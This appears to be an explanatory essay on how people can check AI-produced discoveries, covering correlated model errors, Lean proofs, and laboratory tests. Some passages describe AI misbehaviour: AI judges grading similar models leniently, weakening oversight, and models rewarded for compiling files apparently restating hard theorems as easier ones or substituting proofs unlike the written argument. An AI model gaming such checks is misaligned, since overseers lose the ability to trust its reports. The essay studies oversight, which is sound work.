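The usefulness of a second model depends on how far its errors differ from the first one's. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Error consistency measures how far the observed figure exceeds this:

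$$k = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

If the observed figure is 90%, k is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. The two models then have half their errors in common, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend in other data. Models often choose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models do so more often.

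Faulty answer keys could account for part of this. If the key is wrong and two models give the true answer, they will appear to share a mistake, and this happens more often as models improve. Even so, the trend weakens the hope that a second AI system will catch what the first one misses.

Similarity weakens supervision in training as well. Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that student models gained more from a weak supervisor on tasks where the two models differed more. AI judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

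Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the best model can't be identified until someone has marked the answers. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one about 98.7% of the time.

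Unanimity is stronger evidence than a majority, but it is also less reliable when models tend to make the same errors. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models from three companies which rules a fixed procedure could check. "Keep logs for 24 months" is such a rule, while "make adequate disclosures" needs judgement. When all four models said a fixed procedure could check a rule from financial or AI regulation, they were right about 97% of the time. For rules written for an AI agent, where all four tended to err in the same direction, they were right about 83% of the time. Both percentages are approximate because another AI model supplied the reference labels.

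Rhodes first tried to confirm the models' verdicts by comparing them with another AI judge's. Agreement with the judge rose from 30% to 77% across his test bands, while the share of rules that a fixed procedure could settle stayed the same. He replaced the judge with a test that does not rely on any model's opinion. The system writes the check that a rule implies, alters the records the check reads, and accepts the rule as checkable only if the check responds correctly. This test rejects most of the rules that the four models had wrongly approved, but it also rejects some that a fixed procedure could have settled.

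## AI-written mathematics and proof-checking software

Mathematics offers as good a chance as any subject of safely accepting a discovery that people can't follow, because mathematicians can check a proof without relying on any model's opinion. If somebody writes the proof in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning, a computer can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. The ground truth comes from logic, so it is available even for problems that nobody has solved, and the person who runs the check doesn't have to understand the proof.

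### What Lean checks

AI companies have recently published several proofs with a version in Lean, one of these formal languages. A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. In ordinary symbols, the statement that there is no largest prime number looks like this:

$$\forall n\ \exists p\ (p > n \text{ and } p \text{ is prime})$$

For every number n there is a prime p larger than n. To prove it, multiply all the numbers from 1 to n, add 1, and let p be the smallest prime that divides the result. If p were no larger than n, it would also divide the product, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible.

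A mathematician would accept that argument as it stands, but in Lean the writer has to justify every step using axioms (the system's basic assumptions) or theorems already derived from them. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. Like the verifier in an interactive proof, the kernel doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever supplied the argument, so people can rely on a proof that passes even if it came from an AI system that is usually wrong.

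When Lean accepts a file, mathematicians say that the file compiles. A file can compile with an incomplete proof in two ways. The writer can skip a step with the keyword "sorry" or declare the missing step to be a new axiom. Anyone can search a file for both.

Until very recently, writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, 2026). AI systems now do much of this work by autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's version of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean.

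A checker this strict can cope with the problem that most bold claims are false. Suppose, as before, that only 5% of a model's bold claims are true. Suppose also that AI systems manage to write Lean proofs for 30% of the true ones, and that some flaw in the software lets through 0.1% of the false ones. The share of accepted claims that are true is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.001} \approx 94\%$$

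The human checker in the earlier calculation, who accepted 20% of false claims, reached only 19%.

### What people still have to check

Lean confirms that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people have to confirm that it says what its author meant. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, an AI system is asked to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" for "odd" by mistake. The resulting file can still compile, because both statements are true.

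Small differences in a theorem's statement can determine whether it solves a million-dollar prize problem. In May 2026, the physicist Michael Douglas's project *lgt* completed a Lean proof of a "mass gap" in Yang-Mills theory, with no skipped steps and no added axioms. The prize problem also requires proving a mass gap in Yang-Mills theory, but in continuous space. Douglas's theorem is about a grid of separate points and covers only one range of the theory's parameters. These limits are stated plainly in the project, but an AI system's summary might omit them.

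Translation errors can undo much of the benefit of formal verification. If AI systems in the calculation above turned 5% of the false claims into true formal statements and proved those, the share of accepted claims that are true would fall from 94% to about 24%. Both error rates are invented, but mistranslation is common enough to worry about, as the errors in the translated *Annals of Mathematics* theorems showed.

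Developers could make the problem worse through training. If they reward a model whenever its file compiles, and let it write both the formal statement and the proof, they also reward it for translating a hard theorem into an easier one. They can prevent this by having people finalize the formal statement before the model starts work.

The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. A person checking whether a million-line file proves a given theorem has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. This may still take an expert, but people can finish it.

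### From First Proof to Navier-Stokes

Mathematicians have sometimes found companies' claims about AI mathematics to be wrong. In 2025, OpenAI researchers wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list associated with Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, objected. "Open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found correct solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

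In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a more careful test called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own research, along with encrypted answers, and released the key about a week later. They had not published their proofs, so a model couldn't look them up. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's proofs, which were written in ordinary mathematical language, were probably right. It lowered the number to five after specialists examined them. A company with strong mathematicians on its staff had therefore judged a wrong proof of a research-level result to be probably right.

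Nobody had an encrypted answer to the next problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu \Delta u - \nabla p + f$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how much it resists flowing) and f any outside force. Engineers use the equations every day, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

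On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a smooth fluid flow can break down. An unreleased model, running as about 10,000 agents at once, took 88 hours to find an example, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out as it speeds up. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version of the proof. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force, but the formal statement must specify that the force is smooth. Otherwise, the agents could have made the flow break down by applying an infinite force.

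OpenAI published the Lean code, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can check such a proof by machine without relying on the company's word. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) still added "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Two weeks later, Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, confirmed that the code compiles. He told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians seemed to agree, on that basis, that the proof was correct.

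According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the Clay Institute considers a solution only after an approved outlet has published it and mathematicians have had at least two years to find faults, so it couldn't award the prize for the AI's proposed solution before late 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### 722 manuscripts and a disproved assumption

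On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 groups of results. The release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and revised another 14, together about 2.4% of the total. That figure includes only the problems somebody had noticed, and specialists could hardly have read so many research papers closely in that time. Many of the manuscripts had Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors.

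Another release, on 26 October, included a result that contradicts what most experts believed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver gets a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and has to find out whether any choice of values meets them all. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis says that even the best method needs at least

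$$2^{\delta n}$$

steps for some fixed δ above zero, so the time always grows exponentially. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that hundreds of papers build on the hypothesis. OpenAI's model claims to have disproved it. Training on those experts' opinions would have penalised the model for suggesting this. With a proof, the experts have something to examine besides their own expectations, and the scientists who first proposed the hypothesis have joined the group that is examining it.

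### The Yang-Mills proof

OpenAI handled the third result of 26 October differently. Yang-Mills theory is the mathematics behind physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem, as stated in *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004), is to prove two things: that the quantum version of the theory exists in four-dimensional space, and that it has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI said that its model had proved the first of these.

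OpenAI at first showed the 1,147-page proof only to five physicists (David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov) because it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician and persistent critic of hype in physics, followed the episode on his blog. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Woit (2026) reports that a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI on its releases called for immediate publication.

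On 10 November, the five said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They released the code and, later in November, the 1,147 pages. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* describes their assessments of the main result as mostly comparing the Lean code with the claims in ordinary language.

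That comparison is the right one to make, and the dispute is about it. Physicists usually build such a theory from approximations, for example on a grid of points inside a box, and then make the grid finer and the box larger. Ideally, the approximations settle down to a single limit. A weaker kind of proof shows only that some selection of them does. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … never settles down, but every second term starting from the first gives 0, 0, 0, …, which has the limit 0, and the remaining terms have the limit 1.

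Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's model has proved only this weaker kind of existence. He quotes Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem as specifically excluding it unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit, such as a mass gap. The paper says it doesn't prove that the limit is unique, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*.

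The people who wrote the description seem more favourable. Jaffe was one of the five who declared themselves satisfied, and Edward Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Their standing gives their opinions some weight, but it doesn't address the sentence Woit quotes. This disagreement would remain even if every line of the Lean code were right, because it is about whether the formal statement captures what "exists" means in the prize problem.

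In its announcement, OpenAI also referred to a "unified completion of the Standard Model", physicists' theory of elementary particles. Woit objects that the theory in question has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. Lean can confirm that a theory with certain properties exists, but physicists have to decide whether it fits that description.

The episodes had reached these stages by late November 2026:

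| Result | The company's claim | What people outside the company have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof (February) | Six of ten proofs probably right, later five | Specialists found a flaw in one of the six |
| Navier-Stokes (8 September) | Solves the prize problem | The Lean code compiles, and mathematicians widely accept the theorem |
| 722 manuscripts (6 October) | Solutions or progress on 372 groups of results | No overall verdict; OpenAI has withdrawn three and revised 14 |
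| Exponential Time Hypothesis (26 October) | The hypothesis is false | Specialists had begun to examine the proof |
| Yang-Mills (26 October) | Proves the existence part of the prize problem | Five physicists whom OpenAI chose accept that the Lean code matches the problem; Woit disputes this |

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Even if a Lean file proves the right theorem, it may not support the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis and colleagues show this with a claim about a cubic polynomial:

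$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are at least zero for these values of x. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1, but the factorisation gives −1. The correct factorisation is

$$p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$$

and from this the claim does follow, because a square is never negative and x + 1 is at least zero when x is at least −1. Asked to turn the faulty argument into a Lean proof that compiles, the model found the correct factorisation and used that instead. Somebody who saw only that the file compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

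The model's behavior was reasonable, since a faithful translation of a false step could not have compiled. When the only test is whether a file compiles, an AI system can keep revising its proof until it passes, even if the proof no longer matches the written argument. In another example, the model replaced a correct proof about matrices with a different correct proof.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper with its Lean code. One step of the paper undoes a derivative: given a function F on a flat square whose opposite edges join up, it finds the function whose rate of change in a certain direction, N, is F. The paper limits the size of the answer and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5:

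$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\quad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The difference comes from adding up waves. Both proofs split F into waves, each with a frequency k, a pair of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, the wave at frequency k has a size of at most about 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives of the answer multiplies this by |k|^m, and undoing the derivative can multiply it by another |k|, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like

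$$\sum_r r \cdot \frac{1}{r^3} = \sum_r \frac{1}{r^2}$$

which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, so it has 1/|k|⁴ to add up, which is easier.

The Lean result is weaker because it requires F to have an extra derivative. F is smooth here, so it has derivatives of every order, and the extra requirement evidently did not affect the final theorem, which still compiles. The mismatch also does not suggest that the paper's bound is false, since the sum it relies on is finite. But no part of the Lean code that Bastounis and colleagues examined confirms that bound, so a mathematician who used the bound in other work would be relying on the paper alone.

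They found a larger difference in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper cites a published theorem here, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact and reaches a bound that is hard to compare with the paper's. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment instead of almost every moment. When they told GPT-6 Astra their concerns, it reported each mismatch in a little over three minutes. They called checking by hand "delicate and highly time consuming".

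Their conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They write that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

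Bastounis and colleagues do overstate one point, that a correct formal proof says nothing about the correctness of the written one. A sound proof can exist only if the theorem is true, so learning that the theorem is true has to help a little. Suppose a reader gave the theorem a 50% chance of being true and the written proof a 40% chance of being sound. Once Lean has settled that the theorem is true, the second figure should rise to

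$$\frac{0.40}{0.50} = 80\%$$

The reader still has no idea which of the paper's steps to doubt.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues prove that building an autoformaliser that never mistranslates is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop.

Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number (0, 1, 2, …) for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that

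$$(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$$

Even a remark that looks this simple can be mistranslated. Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It always has a solution, x = n and y = 0, so no such n exists and r is undefined. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage. The obvious Lean version compiles anyway, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, so the remark becomes 4 = 4.

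To avoid this trap for every equation, a translator would have to work out whether a suitable n exists. With a hypothetical box that solves the halting problem, it could check whether the equation has a solution for n = 0, because a program that tries all the possibilities stops exactly when it finds one. It could then check n = 1, n = 2 and so on, but if every n has a solution, it would go on checking for ever. According to the theorem, no better way of using the box avoids this if the equations can have nine or more unknowns besides n. Bastounis and colleagues obtain harder and harder problems, without limit, by making the definitions more elaborate.

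The theorem matters less in practice than it sounds, because it applies to a translator that must give a correct answer for every possible text, not to one that may say "I can't tell". A human translator would face the same problem, and mathematicians deal with it by proving that something exists before they use it. An autoformaliser could require such a proof. Similarly, programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, even though they can't solve the halting problem in general.

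The theorem also doesn't estimate how often real translations go wrong, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. In its paper, Meta claimed success for 56% of the target statements in one book. Bastounis and colleagues quote a reader, Jack McCarthy, who could not find a single statement in that book's translation without a fatal error. Another reader found that the results proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly those that Lean's shared library already contained. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI systems.

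Lean experts caught these errors quickly. They can give the same attention to a famous theorem, because many people will want to read its formal statement. But when a release has hundreds of less famous results, people have to read hundreds of formal statements, even if every file compiles.

### Does a proof need a reader?

Mathematicians can use Lean to confirm that a theorem is true without learning why it is true. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the 166-page Navier-Stokes proof "is not written for humans" and complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

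In September, Maynard and 24 other Fields medallists signed a statement on AI in mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues quote a passage in which the medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and worry that a flood of true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, has said the AI companies are doing only one part of the job.

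Many of the same people welcome the technology. Gómez-Serrano uses AI in his own research and thinks the Navier-Stokes proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called OpenAI's paper terribly written, but he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI tools to prove a related result about fluids without friction. Scientific American reports that they verified the result in Lean. Buckmaster admits that their paper, published in a hurry, isn't very well written either. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician named Wood criticises an AI proof for not crediting similar ideas in earlier papers, but says the latest models should surprise any mathematician who hasn't been using them.

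The argument over unreadable proofs is older than AI mathematics. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. A computer checked well over a thousand cases in their proof, far too many for anyone to work through by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that a traditional proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. He thought mathematicians could accept the theorem only by changing what they meant by a proof to include something closer to experimental evidence.

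Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about mathematicians on Mars, including a genius named Simon who has proved many important theorems in the ordinary way. Later, Simon begins to announce results, saying that he has verified the proofs himself but that they are too long to write out. His colleagues trust him so completely that "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, and is better justified only because there is evidence that computers are reliable.

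Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof only to find out whether it is one. He argued that another way of finding out would be a new method of checking and wouldn't change the meaning of "proof". Lean fits Teller's description well. People wrote its kernel and can read it, other programmers have written independent checkers, and anyone who doubts a result can run the check again without having to trust the AI system that found the proof.

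But for the same reason, a Lean proof gives people little basis for trusting the system's other claims. The unreleased model that found the Navier-Stokes proof also produced the 722 manuscripts, including the three that OpenAI withdrew. When a manuscript has no Lean proof and no specialist has worked through it, its readers are in the same position as Simon's colleagues. They know the system has a brilliant record, but they can't yet tell whether this result is correct.

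## AI discoveries tested in the laboratory

Claims about proteins, drugs and materials have no formal proof for a computer to check, but people can test many of them by experiment. If a model predicts a protein's shape, biologists can determine the shape in the laboratory without knowing how the model reached its answer. Their measurement then provides the ground truth, even if it contradicts what every expert believes.

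Experiments also give wrong answers. Suppose, as before, that 5% of a model's bold claims are true. Suppose also that an experiment confirms 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, which are common targets when scientists plan a study. The share of confirmed claims that are true is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 46\%$$

If a second laboratory repeats every successful experiment and makes its errors independently, the share rises to about 93%, almost as high as the 94% in the example with Lean. Repetition helps much less if both laboratories misread their instruments in the same way.

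### A blind contest for protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that try to predict it. Every two years, the organisers collect the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found, or expect to find soon, but have not released. Teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the shapes found by experiment, without knowing which team made each prediction.

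The main score measures how many amino acids are close to the right place. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart. If P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of their true positions, and so on, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

A prediction with 70% of its amino acids within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å would score 89.5. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4.

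CASP is a good example of fair checking. The teams couldn't choose the questions or look up the answers, and experts' opinions about which shapes were plausible didn't affect the score. Nobody can follow how AlphaFold arrives at a particular shape, but scoring its predictions didn't require anyone to. However, CASP tests only proteins whose shapes laboratories can determine, so it provides less evidence about predictions for other proteins.

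AlphaFold has since helped with some of the difficult ones. In X-ray crystallography, a detector records how brightly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but not the waves' phases (how their peaks line up), which are needed to locate the atoms. A good guess at the structure supplies approximate phases. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which AlphaFold's prediction worked as the guess after every model based on known structures had failed. A badly wrong guess usually produces a map of the molecule that makes no sense, so these successes are further evidence that the predictions were close.

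### How often confident predictions were wrong

AlphaFold attaches a confidence from 0 to 100 to every amino acid, and experiments can check that too. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with experimental structures:

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Amino acids misplaced by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
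| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

When biologists crystallise the same protein in two different ways, the positions of its atoms differ by a median of 0.3 Å, so some disagreement between AlphaFold's predictions and experiments is normal. But AlphaFold's median error is 0.6 Å even where its confidence is highest.

The team also compared 102 predictions directly with maps of the electrons in the crystals. They looked at side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain and often take part in the protein's chemical reactions. Among amino acids predicted with a confidence of at least 70, 20% had a side chain in a different position from the published structure, and at least 7% were clearly incompatible with the map. For two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. The team used AlphaFold's predictions to calculate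 the maps, which if anything would have made the predictions look more accurate.

These errors matter in drug design. Articles about the 102 structures had named 733 amino acids, presumably because they were important, and AlphaFold's predicted side chains were incompatible with the map for 53 of them (again 7%). The version of AlphaFold in the study also did not account for small molecules that bind to a protein, as most drugs do. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts some of these interactions.

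Still, the table is useful for a protein that nobody has tested. A biologist can see that when confidence was above 90, the error exceeded 2 Å about one time in ten, and can decide whether that is good enough. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming important details by experiment.

### Forty-one new materials, or none

Researchers could check AlphaFold's predictions against reliable measurements, but a 2023 dispute over new materials was about the measurements themselves. A team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley had built A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders according to recipes that AI software chooses. The team reported that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of 58 compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable, and described the 41 as novel.

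A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays bounce off the regularly spaced layers of atoms in a crystal and produce a peak at any angle θ that satisfies

$$\lambda = 2d \sin\theta$$

where λ is the wavelength and d is the distance after which the layers repeat. Software compared the peaks with those expected for the predicted compound and judged whether they matched.

A new compound can have nearly the same peaks as an old one. Suppose two metals occupy the same kind of layer at random, and the layers repeat every 4 Å. If the metals alternated layer by layer instead, the pattern would repeat every 8 Å. With a typical wavelength of 1.54 Å, both versions have a peak where the beam is deflected by 22° (twice θ), but only the alternating version has another at 11°. That extra peak can be weak, so a program that relies mainly on the overall fit could report the alternating compound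 when the powder contains the random mixture.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton examined all the claimed products with their colleagues and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the products were probably known compounds in which elements shared positions in the crystal at random, whereas the predictions had given each element its own position. They also found that the automated analysis was not yet reliable. Ceder acknowledged that a person could have analysed the samples better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

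The robots had made real powders and the instrument had recorded real peaks, but the software misinterpreted the peaks. Repeating the experiments with the same software would probably have confirmed the same false discoveries. The specialists found the problem by applying ordinary crystallography to the published data. Human knowledge therefore stopped a false claim that an automatic check had passed.

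### A hypothesis that matched an unpublished result

Sometimes a laboratory has done the experiment before the model proposes its answer. In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents based on Gemini 2.0 that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question his group had already answered in unpublished work.

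The question was why the same cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria, appear in several species. They make a protective shell similar to a virus's, but not the tail they need to enter another bacterium. A virus's tail usually fits only certain bacteria, but Penadés's group had found that the shells can attach to tails from different viruses. After two days, the co-scientist ranked essentially this explanation first among its hypotheses.

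This was a good test in one respect, because an experiment had already shown the answer but the result had not been published. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no. But his group had published an important part of the answer in 2023, when it reported that cf-PICIs take tails from viruses. The system still had to suggest that the tails could come from a wide range of viruses.

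A single match also can't show a success rate, particularly when it became known because it was impressive. Researchers could estimate the rate by collecting questions from several hundred laboratories with finished but unpublished experiments, then counting how often a model's first hypothesis was right. That would resemble CASP, although marking explanations is harder than measuring distances.

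### A new enzyme system and an old thesis

In September 2026, a dispute began over whether a model had discovered something or drawn on a scientist's unpublished work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that AI agents had found an unfamiliar system in viruses that infect bacteria, involving a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The announcement compared the system to CRISPR, a bacterial defence that researchers also first noticed as an odd repeat in DNA and later adapted for gene editing.

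According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of enzymes called reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed repeating DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe repeating units about 200 letters long and a partner gene, and call the system ART. Biologists already knew of the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that Anthropic's claim of novelty was mainly about the repeats and the partner protein, whose function is unknown.

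The laboratory tests covered a small part of this. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic reanalysed another team's 2022 data on bacteria infected by one of these viruses and found many small RNA molecules that came from the repeats. Its scientists then put the repeats into the bacterium E. coli and found small RNAs again. They have not shown that the enzyme works, that it uses these RNAs, or that the system can edit genes.

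Soon afterwards, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system since 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Mestre had analysed the same 2022 infection data and had identified the RNAs more than a year earlier. He had not published any of this. He says in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his email.

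Mestre thinks Claude may have trained on his material, or Anthropic's scientists may have known more beforehand and guided the search more than they suggested. He considers the second explanation more likely and admits that he has no proof of the first. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. Yoon and colleagues point out that records of the agents' work show Claude finding the repeats by reading the DNA. This is evidence that Claude didn't simply recall the answer, but it might have found the repeats the same way if it had learned something from Mestre's drafts or received a helpful selection of data.

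The RNA measurements would be the same whoever found the system first. Mestre's account also slightly supports the biological finding, although the two groups relied partly on the same data. But the origin of this proposal matters a great deal for whether to trust Claude's next one. If the agents found the system without help, that is some evidence that they can notice things their checkers don't know. If they relied on Mestre's work, the result shows only that they can recover what a scientist has already found. An experiment in E. coli can't distinguish these possibilities, but an outside audit of the training data and the agents' instructions might.

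### Choosing what counts as success

People have to choose what to measure in an experiment, and a poor choice can make a harmful drug look successful. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. In a later trial called CAST, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The heartbeat measurements had been correct, but doctors had assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

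The same problem arises when AI systems carry out the research themselves. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a test by ARIA, a British research funding agency. AI agents ran experiments in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented rules that differ from Earth's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 discovered all five rules of the chemistry world, which is evidence that a model can learn laws that contradict what it has read. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither GPT-5.5 nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three.

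These scores overstate the systems' reliability. Each is the best of three runs, and false rules don't lower it. A model that submitted three true rules and two false ones would score the same as a model that submitted only the three true ones. The designers could tell which rules were true because they had invented the true ones. Scientists with the first model's five rules would have to test each one, and wouldn't know which of three runs was the best.

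### When the measurement becomes the reward

Developers could also use experimental results to train a model, which would avoid some of the problems with human ratings. If the blood-pressure drug slowed the nerve disease in a trial, they would reward the model even if every neurologist had expected the drug to fail.

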